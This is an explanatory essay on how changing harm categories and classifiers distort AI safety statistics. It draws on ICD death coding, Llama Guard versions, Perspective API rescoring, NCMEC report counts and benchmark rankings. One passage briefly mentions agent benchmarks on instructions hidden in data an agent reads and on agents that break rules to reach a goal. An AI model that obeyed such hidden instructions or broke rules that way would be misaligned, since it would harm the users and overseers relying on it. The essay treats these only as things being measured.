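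MIT's tracker also shows that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says about half of all the tracker's reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Some of this may reflect what journalists like to cover, since a fake video of a celebrity makes a better story than a biased credit score. But victims of fraud lose money, and a model card that describes only the model's errors omits the harm done by people who misuse it successfully.

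### Complete lists and short ones

Some critics think companies leave out harms for commercial reasons. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on an effective altruism forum, scored 21 laws, declarations and company frameworks on 29 kinds of risk. The company frameworks scored well on technical safety but left out market concentration, job losses and the capture of institutions. The post argues that companies write rules for risks that could interrupt their business and leave out the risks they contribute to.

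This is plausible, and it fits the company policies in *AIR 2024*, which leave out harm to workers. But one person did the scoring, and commercial interest can't easily explain why only 3% of the federal documents mention the concentration of power, since government officials don't sell AI models. Lobbying may be part of the reason, but a bigger part is probably that it's hard to write a rule about a harm with no clear culprit.

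There is also a good argument for leaving some harms out, because a short list that people can apply may protect the public better than a complete one they can't. A tester can write prompts about bomb-making and judge whether the answers would help a bomber, but it is hard to imagine a prompt that tests for unemployment. Mentioning a harm doesn't guarantee protection either. Of the 38 federal documents that mention environmental harm, only two set out detailed measures against it.

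The argument works best for filters and benchmarks, where people or models must apply the categories consistently thousands of times. It is much weaker for governments and for companies' overall risk policies. Governments already collect employment statistics, and companies know how much electricity they use, so neither needs a prompt to measure these harms.

Some of the harms left out are easy to test, so the difficulty of testing can't justify every omission. For example, researchers published a test for caste bias in 2023 that needs only pairs of sentences.

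## Keeping results comparable when the categories change

Adding a missing harm to a list makes new figures harder to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a company's filter flags 2,000 of every 100,000 messages as hateful in 2025 and 3,000 in 2026. A reader can't tell from these totals whether users sent more hateful messages, the company widened its definition (for example, by adding caste), or the company retrained the filter and it now catches messages it used to miss.

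If the company kept the 2025 messages, it can find out by running the 2026 filter over them. Suppose the filter flags 2,600. The messages have not changed, so the extra 600 must come from the new definition or the new filter. The rest of the increase, from 2,600 to 3,000, comes from what users sent. To separate the effect of the definition from that of the filter, people would also have to label a sample of the messages under both definitions.

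### Coding the same deaths twice

American health statisticians have used this method since at least the fifth revision of the ICD, which the country adopted in 1939. The best-documented case is the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, which the United States made for deaths from 1999 onwards. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and classified them again under ICD-10. They managed this for 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

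comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means that the change of list made no difference to the total. Several important causes were far from 1.

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Pneumonia more often counts as the result of another condition |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 0.8527 | The certificate must make clear that the vehicle had a motor |
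| Heart disease | 0.9858 | "Cardiac arrest" no longer counts if the certificate gives a more specific cause |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | It takes precedence over pneumonia, and now includes septic shock |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | It now includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia" |

The pneumonia figure fell because the international rules for choosing the underlying cause of death changed, not because of a new definition of pneumonia. Official statistics give each death only one underlying cause. Suppose a woman has a stroke, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies. The ICD-10 rules treat pneumonia as an obvious consequence of many more conditions than the ICD-9 rules did, so her death is more likely to be attributed to the stroke.

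A small change in a ratio can still involve many people. Heart disease lost only 1.4% of its deaths, but that was 8,841 deaths in the sample. A ratio can also stay close to 1 because movements into and out of a category nearly cancel. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, although many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and others moved out of it to HIV. A statistician needs the full table of old codes against new ones to see these movements.

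Mistakes in the software that assigns the codes also affect the results of double coding. Errors in the program's decision tables, which the statisticians planned to correct, caused part of the fall in tuberculosis and viral hepatitis. The ratio therefore combines the effects of the definition and the classifier, as the 2,600 messages did in the invented example.

The sample was missing most of the certificates that the software rejected. These made up about a fifth of the total, more than 450,000, and staff had coded only 13,703 of them by hand when the report came out. They included rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery, so Anderson and colleagues published no ratios for those categories. An AI company that compared two filters only on easy messages would have the same problem.

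### Correcting a death count

To compare 1998 with 1999, a statistician multiplies the 1998 count by the ratio, which estimates what the count would have been under ICD-10. The table shows this calculation for the official US counts.

| | Influenza and pneumonia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 1998, under ICD-9 | 91,871 | 22,725 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.6982 | 1.5536 |
| Corrected deaths in 1998 | 64,144 | 35,306 |
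| Deaths in 1999, under ICD-10 | 63,730 | 44,536 |
| Change before correction | −31% | +96% |
| Change after correction | −0.6% | +26% |

Without the correction, deaths from influenza and pneumonia would appear to have fallen by nearly a third in a year, though almost all of that fall came from the new rules.

The corrected rise in Alzheimer's deaths is probably still too high, because the ratio came from 1996 certificates and doctors' wording was changing. Such changes can make a ratio out of date within two years, even when neither list changes. ICD-9 put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, and deaths in that category rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. Anderson and colleagues therefore estimated that the ratio for 1998 was at least 1.69, which gives a corrected count of about 38,400 and a rise of 16%.

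Ratios also have a margin of error. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives a corrected count of 379 septicaemia deaths in the state for 1998, with a range of 375.3 to 382.7. The 1999 count of 376 falls within that range, so the department concluded that deaths had not changed substantially. But the range covers only the uncertainty in the ratio, and a count of this size also varies by about 19 from year to year by chance. The comparison therefore could not have detected a small real change.

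The CDC, the US public health agency, warns that national ratios may not suit particular age groups, races or sexes, because these groups die of different causes. Countries differ too, and Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* describes how Canada double-coded its own 1999 deaths. For the same reason, a correction an AI company derives from English messages may be wrong for Arabic ones.

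### Preparing for ICD-11

The same work has started for ICD-11. *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US* (Anderson, 2023) lists a comparability study among the tasks for the United States. The country took seven years to start using ICD-10 for deaths after the WHO published the list of codes in 1992. Most of the time and money went into revising the coding software and its decision tables. Revising them again for ICD-11 will be hard to avoid. In a pilot project on one automatic coding program, the WHO's mapping tools could translate some of the rules, but most needed revision by hand.

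Early results from Lebanon suggest that the new list will also change the totals. Harb, Sinno and colleagues (2026) compared ICD-10 with ICD-11 and found that 17 of the 20 leading causes of death were the same, but in a different order. There were 3.4 deaths from noncommunicable diseases for every death from a communicable disease under ICD-10, and 2.3 under ICD-11. Anyone who compared an ICD-10 year with an ICD-11 year might conclude from the change in classification alone that infections were spreading.

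### Crosswalks

Double coding requires the original records. When researchers have only the old labels, they can use a crosswalk, a table that maps each category in one list to one or more categories in another.

A crosswalk works well when each old category has exactly one new equivalent, and it also works when several old categories merge. ICD-9 had three codes for essential hypertension and ICD-10 has one, so a statistician can add the old counts. But nobody can recover the three original counts from the new total.

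Splitting a category causes the opposite problem. ICD-9 had one code for a heart attack, while ICD-10 has six, mostly for different parts of the heart. The old code does not record which part was affected. A statistician could divide the old deaths in the proportions found in a double-coded sample, which might give good totals but would not show which code is right for any particular patient.

Categories with matching names can still count different cases. ICD-9's codes for influenza and pneumonia, 480 to 487, correspond to J10 to J18 in ICD-10. A researcher who relied on that crosswalk would expect the same set of deaths to produce about equal counts under both revisions, but the ICD-10 count is only 0.7 times the ICD-9 count. The crosswalk matches the names of diseases but not the rules for choosing between them. A crosswalk between two AI harm taxonomies has the same weakness if it matches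 their headings without checking how labellers applied them.

### The Llama Guard lists

Meta has changed the categories of its Llama Guard models twice.

| Version | Date | Categories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 6 | Meta's own list |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | Adopts the MLCommons hazards, except defamation and elections |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | 14 | Adds defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse (using a chatbot's ability to run code for an attack) |
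| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 14 | Same list, but a new model that also reads images |

A company that kept the labels from the first version could compare them with results from Llama Guard 3 using the rough crosswalk below, which is based on the definitions.

| First version | Likely categories in Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Violent crimes; hate |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
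| Guns and illegal weapons | Non-violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Controlled substances | Non-violent crimes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Criminal planning | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes |
| No equivalent | Defamation; specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; elections; code interpreter abuse |

Only the suicide and self-harm category has a simple match. If the old log contains 1,000 messages under "violence and hate", the company can't tell how many were hateful. Converting the new labels into the old ones also fails, because "non-violent crimes" includes drug dealing, unlicensed guns and fraud, which the first version kept in separate categories. The company would have to run Llama Guard 3 on the old messages, if it still has them.

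The short codes that the models return can also mislead, because their meanings change between versions. S9 means hate in Llama Guard 2 but indiscriminate weapons in Llama Guard 3. Hate moved to S10, which used to mean suicide and self-harm. If a log recorded the code but not the version, weapons requests would appear to replace hate speech on the day of the upgrade.

Results can also change when the categories stay the same. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and 4 on the same Russian requests, disguised with tricks such as swapped characters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless requests and missed 38% of the harmful ones, while Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 24% and missed 16%. A company that upgraded would probably have seen more messages flagged, even with the same categories and users. The researchers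 wrote the test themselves and ran each model once, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Oblakov and colleagues also published a crosswalk from their 14 categories to the Llama Guard 3 codes. They map four of their categories to hate: offensive language, religion, discrimination and Nazi propaganda. Offensive language accounts for 6,981 (64%) of the 10,886 training examples in these four categories. Someone who converted the labels and counted "hate" would therefore mostly be counting insults and swearing, which need not target a protected group.

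#### Two lists with no exact match

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case. They built a guard model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text or image, using one taxonomy to generate training examples and another to test it. The training taxonomy has 73 categories at its most detailed level and the test taxonomy has 52, and none of the detailed categories maps one-to-one between them.

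The broad headings look much more alike, since 10 of the 12 in the test taxonomy have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy. But the training list has 15 detailed categories for hate, compared with four in the test list. For sexual content, the training list divides material by how explicit it is, while the test list also separates consensual material from assault and harassment. Matching the headings can't convert one set of sexual content labels into the other, because a label for explicitness doesn't record consent.

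Calvi and colleagues made the taxonomies different on purpose, to check that the model had not just memorised its training categories. Their result shows that two lists can cover mostly the same subjects and still have no exact conversion between them, but it doesn't show how far ordinary lists differ.

### Pinned versions and calibrated scores

Software developers avoid some of these problems with version pinning, which means naming the exact version of a model or test and using it until they choose to change. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, does this in its widely used evaluation software by giving each test a version number, which contributors must raise when a change affects results. A paper can then report the test version with each score.

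OpenAI's moderation service makes pinning harder. In its guide, the company tells developers to request "omni-moderation-latest", which refers to whichever model is current. OpenAI has published test results under a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, but the guide's examples don't use it. Developers who follow the guide get improvements automatically, but may not notice when a new model scores the same message differently.

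When OpenAI expanded the list to 13 categories, it tried to keep existing apps working. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* describes the update as backwards compatible. A developer who replied to the announcement found that requests that named no model still went to an older one. For these requests, the official Python library returned an empty value for the two new "illicit" categories, which meant that the model had not checked for them. A company that counted these empty values as zeros would see its count of illicit requests rise from zero when it switched to the new model, even if the requests themselves had not changed.

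#### What a score of 0.8 means

OpenAI also said that the new model's scores were calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of messages that score 0.8 for a category belong in it. The company expected calibration to let developers keep the same thresholds when it released later models.

The older scores did not have this property. The same developer ran one text through both models. Its harassment score rose from 0.46 with the old model to 0.89 with the new one, while its graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. An app with a threshold of 0.4 would have blocked the text under both categories before the change, but only for harassment afterwards. One text isn't enough to tell how common such differences were, but it shows why developers had to choose new thresholds.

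Calibration makes later changes easier but can't guarantee that scores stay comparable. OpenAI now warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model, and that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibration. A model that is well calibrated on test data full of harmful examples will also give scores that are too high on a site where harmful messages are rare. And if OpenAI widened its definition of "illicit", a score of 0.8 could still mean an 80% chance that a message fits the category, but the category would cover more kinds of messages.

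A developer can recalibrate by keeping a few thousand human-labelled messages, scoring them again when the model changes, and resetting the threshold. This is a small version of double coding, and it works only if the developer knows that the model has changed.

### Perspective API

Perspective API is an example of a classifier that changed without notice while thousands of people depended on it. Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched it in 2017 as a service that scores a comment's toxicity between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments. Researchers adopted it because it was free, fast and easy to use, and later because earlier studies had used it.

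Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that the instructions for labellers required only one of these two conditions. A rude joke that is unlikely to drive anyone away can therefore be labelled toxic without meeting the definition. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave, since Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

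The scores were also hard to interpret. Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, the same score would mean about an 8% chance on a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic.

Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly, with good reason, since people invent new slurs and the older models made embarrassing mistakes. But users could not request an earlier version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

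#### The same texts, scored again

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, so that researchers could give a language model the prompt and see whether it wrote something toxic. The creators had scored the texts with Perspective by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023.

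The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, according to the paper, but the counts in its table, 21,744 and 11,676, give a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The texts were identical, so the whole change came from Perspective. Health statisticians would call this a comparability ratio of 0.54, which is further from 1 than the ratio for influenza and pneumonia.

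This affected a well-known ranking from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. HELM had tested 37 language models and published the share of each model's outputs that Perspective labelled toxic. It scored each model when the model joined, so models that joined at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, the shares changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. In the table, rank 1 is the least toxic.

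| Model | Share labelled toxic | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-curie-001 | 10.7% before, 9.0% after | 35th before, 23rd after |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | 10.1% both times | 31st before, 34th after |
| An early Anthropic model | 9.3% before, 9.5% after | 26th before, 31st after |

HELM had been running for only about six months when text-davinci-002 dropped three places, although its own result had not changed. The models at the top mostly kept their positions, so the old ranking was still good enough for finding the least toxic ones. It was unreliable in the lower half, where many models were within a percentage point or two of each other.

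Studies of methods for making models less toxic had a similar problem. To save work, researchers often copied older methods' results from earlier papers and scored only their own. Rescoring one recent method, UDDIA, within months of its publication lowered its main toxicity measure from 33.2% to 23.6%. The other methods' figures fell too, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had originally.

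Rescoring only part of the data can create a new error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they rescore a model's answers but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the newer Perspective scores as non-toxic. The model then appears safer than it would if they had rescored the prompts too.

#### The closure

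Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind and that the company will not help users move to another one.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers to see what researchers had used it for.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing Perspective with other classifiers | 83 |
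| Testing language models or their prompts | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

The first author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model that checked the work assigned the same use 80% of the time. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but researchers used Perspective as a measuring tool in well over half of the papers. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check those measurements by rerunning it.

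To limit the damage, the team scored 77 public datasets with Perspective between May and August 2026 and released the scores for about 5.9 million texts. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its results with Perspective's. The release contains only scores and identifiers, so they will have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared.

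The archive preserves Perspective as it was in the summer of 2026. It can't show how the 2019 or 2022 versions would have scored most of these texts, which a reader of an older paper would need to know. RealToxicityPrompts is a useful exception, because researchers now have scores for it from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Jigsaw never published version numbers, so the time of each request is the only record of which version was used.

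Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the old models and the instructions for labellers. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about theirs. OpenAI's moderation service is free, belongs to one company and can change without getting a new name, so researchers who switch to it could end up with the same problem.

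### The cost of keeping a scheme stable

One option is to change categories and classifiers as rarely as possible, which keeps trends comparable but also preserves mistakes. In 2020 Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to a sentence that described Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, as a football club. By 2023 the score was 0.01. A sentence that began by defining arthropods as invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Much of the drop in toxic prompts may have come from such corrections, though Pozzobon and colleagues did not check how many of the 10,000 changes were right. If Jigsaw had frozen the model for researchers, websites would have kept blocking harmless comments.

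The old medical categories had similar faults. Under ICD-9, deaths certified as "Alzheimer's dementia" did not count as Alzheimer's deaths. Keeping that rule would have given a smooth trend but missed a large and growing share of the deaths.

A frozen classifier doesn't guarantee a fair comparison over time either. If people invent insults that the classifier can't recognise, the measured rate of abuse will fall while the real rate stays the same. The ICD-9 count of Alzheimer's deaths had this problem in the late 1990s, when it rose slowly because more doctors were using a phrase that ICD-9 put under another code.

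Frequent changes also create work, because each one requires new software, new training for the people who apply the categories and another comparison with the old results. If a list changes every few months, statisticians have to multiply several ratios to compare distant years, and the errors accumulate. People who run a benchmark therefore have a good reason to save small improvements for a planned new version.

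The best compromise is usually to change the scheme and run the old and new versions together for a while. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest a low-effort way to do this for benchmarks such as HELM. The organisers keep a fixed set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, they rescore every older model and mark or remove any results they can't update.

Applying both old and new categories to the same items would be faster for AI companies than for health departments, because software can score millions of texts in a few weeks, while hundreds of thousands of death certificates needed a trained coder. But governments keep the certificates and the old ICD manuals, so a statistician could still code a 2026 death under ICD-9. Nobody outside Jigsaw can run the 2020 version of Perspective. Companies also have good privacy reasons to delete users' messages, so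 they may need to build a fixed set of public or invented texts for the comparison.

How long to keep an old version depends on its use. A filter that blocks harmless comments should change as soon as its owner has a better one, because every error affects users. Researchers who study trends need the old version for longer, and they don't need it to make decisions about anyone. A company can serve both groups by moving its filter to the new model while keeping the old model available under a fixed name.

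## What categories do to counts, rankings and model behaviour

Double coding measures how far a new definition has changed a total. It would be better to estimate the change before adopting the definition, because the total can affect who gets treatment or which model a company buys. The American Psychiatric Association tried to do so when it changed the diagnostic criteria for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 2013, but had very little evidence.

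### A wider definition of ADHD

DSM-IV required some ADHD symptoms to have caused impairment before the age of 7. DSM-5 requires several symptoms before the age of 12, but they need not have caused impairment then. A 25-year-old woman who was restless and forgetful at ten but coped well at school can therefore meet the new rule but not the old one. Her current symptoms must still interfere with her life.

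*A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) assessed the evidence for this change using the Checklist for Modifying Disease Definitions, eight questions that an international group published in 2017. The reviewers were not neutral about the checklist, since they included its first author, Jenny Doust. Allen Frances, who had campaigned against DSM-5, also helped write it. But any committee should be able to answer its questions.

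The table also applies them to an invented proposal for OpenAI to add emotional reliance as a category in its moderation service, so that apps can flag users who are too attached to a chatbot.

| Question | ADHD age rule | Emotional reliance as a moderation category |
|---|---|---|
| How does the new definition differ from the old one? | Higher age limit; early symptoms need not cause impairment | No old definition; the new one must exclude ordinary affection |
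| How many more people will it cover? | 0.1% of children, from one study of the age limit alone | 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, by OpenAI's estimate |
| What prompted the change? | Evidence that the limit of 7 was arbitrary | Research and lawsuits |
| How well does it predict outcomes that matter? | 14 studies, with mixed results | Unknown; heavier users reported more loneliness in a four-week trial |
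| Do people apply it consistently and accurately? | No study of clinicians using the new rule | Unknown; clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but about the chatbot's answers |
| How do the newly included people benefit? | Two drug studies without control groups | Perhaps a prompt to see friends; untested |
| How does it harm them? | No study of harm from the diagnosis | Perhaps less privacy, or the loss of a valued companion; untested |
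| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | The committee could not know | Nobody can know yet |

The estimate of 0.1% came from a study of 2,322 British twins. At age 12, 66 of them had enough symptoms for a diagnosis and had shown symptoms before they were 7. Raising the age limit from 7 to 12 added two children. The committee concluded that the effect on the number of diagnoses would be negligible, but nobody had tested what would happen without the impairment requirement. Two later studies found larger increases from the age limit alone.

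The twin researchers recorded symptoms as the children grew up, whereas a doctor often has to ask an adult what they remember. In one study the committee considered, parents and patients gave a later age for when symptoms started when researchers asked again after five years. This is a good argument for a higher age limit, since a strict one excludes people who misremember. It also means the higher limit will probably add more people in a clinic than it did in the twin study.

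Sanders and colleagues conclude that the committee could have left the rule alone, or at most raised the age and kept the impairment requirement. That seems right, because critics had evidence against the age limit of 7, but nobody had produced any against the impairment requirement. The review doesn't show that the change caused overdiagnosis. Prescriptions for ADHD drugs have risen in several countries, but in Britain they were already rising long before 2013.

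For emotional reliance, the second question would need a separate answer for each product, because a companionship app might flag a much larger share of its users than ChatGPT would. The checklist suits this category because reliance, like a disorder, can get better or worse over time. It is less useful for a category such as bomb-making instructions, where the outcome that matters is an attack, and attacks are too rare for anyone to check whether flagged messages predict them.

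### The surge in "generative AI" reports

American technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. The reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

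The public first heard about the surge in mid-2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* reported a rise from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times gave a figure of 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated images of abuse "flooding the internet". According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, news reports repeated the claim for months, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

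In January 2026 Bloomberg published a different explanation, which also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Most of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data it had collected to train its AI models. Its software compared each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the files may not have shown abuse.

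NCMEC later published a breakdown.

| What the 2025 reports described | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | More than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Other companies' finds in training data | More than 12,000 |
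| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Amazon therefore accounted for about 73% of the 2025 total. Amazon's AI division had filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn, so the company also accounted for about three-quarters of the increase from 2024. Reports from everyone else still rose steeply, from about 36,000 to 400,000 if all of Amazon's 2024 reports had the box ticked.

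It is less clear how much newly generated material those 400,000 reports contain. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that 182,000 involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI material. That total appears to combine three rows of the table, including 145,000 reports from the row about files that users engaged with or altered. Only about 7,000 reports clearly describe generating or possessing AI-made material.

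Other evidence suggests that such material is becoming more common. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures depend on how hard the analysts look, but they are at least counts of images rather than of ticked boxes.

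The companies' labels also missed many AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 files from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. Relying on the companies' labels would therefore have exaggerated the problem in some respects while hiding part of it.

Pfefferkorn blames both NCMEC, which had known for at least a year that companies ticked the box for different reasons, and Amazon, which could have explained its reports in a few sentences. NCMEC replied that a better form helps only if companies fill it in, and that Amazon's reports did not even include the files. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the detail needed for action (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

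NCMEC has since changed the 2025 total on its website to "more than 400,000" and no longer mentions Amazon there. The number of reports in which AI's role is unclear rose from 133,000 to 200,000. Childlight, a child safety research institute, used the new total to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023 (EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026)). With the old total, the rise would have been about 31,800%.

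Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of real children, and mixtures of the two. These would help investigators, but they would not have prevented the misunderstanding about Amazon. Preventing it would have required a field on the form for where the company found the file, such as a training dataset or a user's account.

A change in the law can affect a count in the same way as a vague checkbox. In 2024 Congress required companies to report child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). In this case NCMEC attributed the rise to the new requirement when it published the figures, much as health statisticians publish comparability ratios with a new list of diseases.

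### How splitting a category can reverse a ranking

A list of categories can also determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average failure rate across three categories. If its organisers split the third category in two, the ranking can change even if each model fails both halves at the same rate as before.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Mean of three | Mean after the split |
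|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 8% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Model B | 5% | 5% | 3% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

Model A was safer on the old list and model B is safer on the new one, although neither model has changed. The split gave more weight to the subject on which A is weak. If *w* is the share of the average that comes from the third category, and the other two divide the rest equally, the scores are:

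model A = 2(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 2 + 6*w*

model B = 5(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 5 − 2*w*

A and B tie when *w* is 0.375. Three equal categories give a *w* of 0.333, so A wins. The split raises *w* to 0.5, so B wins. An organiser who splits a category for clarity may not notice that the weights also change.

A benchmark can avoid the problem by averaging over prompts instead of categories, because relabelling the same prompts doesn't change how many a model fails. But then each category's weight depends on how many prompts it has, and a team that splits a category often writes more prompts for each half.

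*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting each failure rate by how often such requests occur in real use. In OpenAI's early sample of user prompts, self-harm was more than twice as common as hateful threats, so a 1% failure rate on self-harm would produce more than twice as many bad answers as the same rate on hateful threats. Weighting doesn't change how models rank within a category, but it can change how they rank overall. Weights based on frequency alone also ignore severity, so requests for help with a nerve agent, which are very rare, would barely affect the total.

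Rankings can also change with another part of the definition, the rule for what counts as a failure. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes a test in which a judge model graded six models' answers under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. On average, the rankings from two sets of instructions differed in the order of fewer than one of the 15 possible pairs of models. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and most reversals occurred among the four in the middle, which had similar failure rates.

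*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found larger changes in the ranking of small language models. Some graders give an ambiguous answer half a point. Scoring these answers differently changed the ranking substantially on three benchmarks but very little on a fourth, Simple Safety Tests, which had fewer ambiguous answers.

Rankings can disagree even more between benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four tests, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while four random orderings would average 0.25. The tests may all be sound, because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at spotting hidden instructions. But a single ranking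 of "agent safety" would depend heavily on which kinds of harm it included.

Buyers can therefore trust a large gap between two models more than a small one, as the changes in HELM's toxicity ranking also suggested. They can also look at the scores for the categories that matter for their own product, but these are also flawed because AILuminate counts every unsafe answer under the category of the prompt. As Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, a prompt about defamation could lead a model to help with a non-violent crime, and the failure would count as defamation.

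### How categories steer training

Developers increasingly use language models to write training examples for safety filters, and use a list of harms to tell the models what to write. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this process for a guard model from Astroware AI, a small American company.

The developers wrote 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the words it shares with legitimate requests and the innocent topics closest to it. For arson, these include the word "accelerant" and the work of fire investigators. A language model then wrote pairs of prompts with similar vocabulary but different intentions, such as one from an arsonist and one from an investigator. The developers varied the style and level of detail, translated prompts into other languages, and ended with about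 1.26 million examples.

They argue that "coverage completeness is bounded by taxonomy resolution". If a developer asks a language model for prompts about violence, it tends to write the same few obvious kinds. Asking separately about arson, poisoning and dozens of other subjects produces more variety. By the same reasoning, a harm with no subcategory will get few examples or none. Messages from real users might include such a harm by chance, but a generator that works through a list mostly won't produce it. HaloGuard's list is unusually long, with policies on animal cruelty and eating disorders and a catch-all for general harm, but none of its 29 policies on harmful content is about emotional reliance on a chatbot.

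The smaller version of HaloGuard missed an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless ones across seven benchmarks. It had the best overall score of the open guard models in the comparison, some of which were more than 30 times its size. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the detailed list, because the models also differ in training data and design.

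HaloGuard's developers reviewed its remaining errors and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to miss were mislabelled in the benchmarks. Some probably were, but HaloGuard and the benchmarks define harm differently, so developers who check such cases may be treating their own policy as the correct answer.

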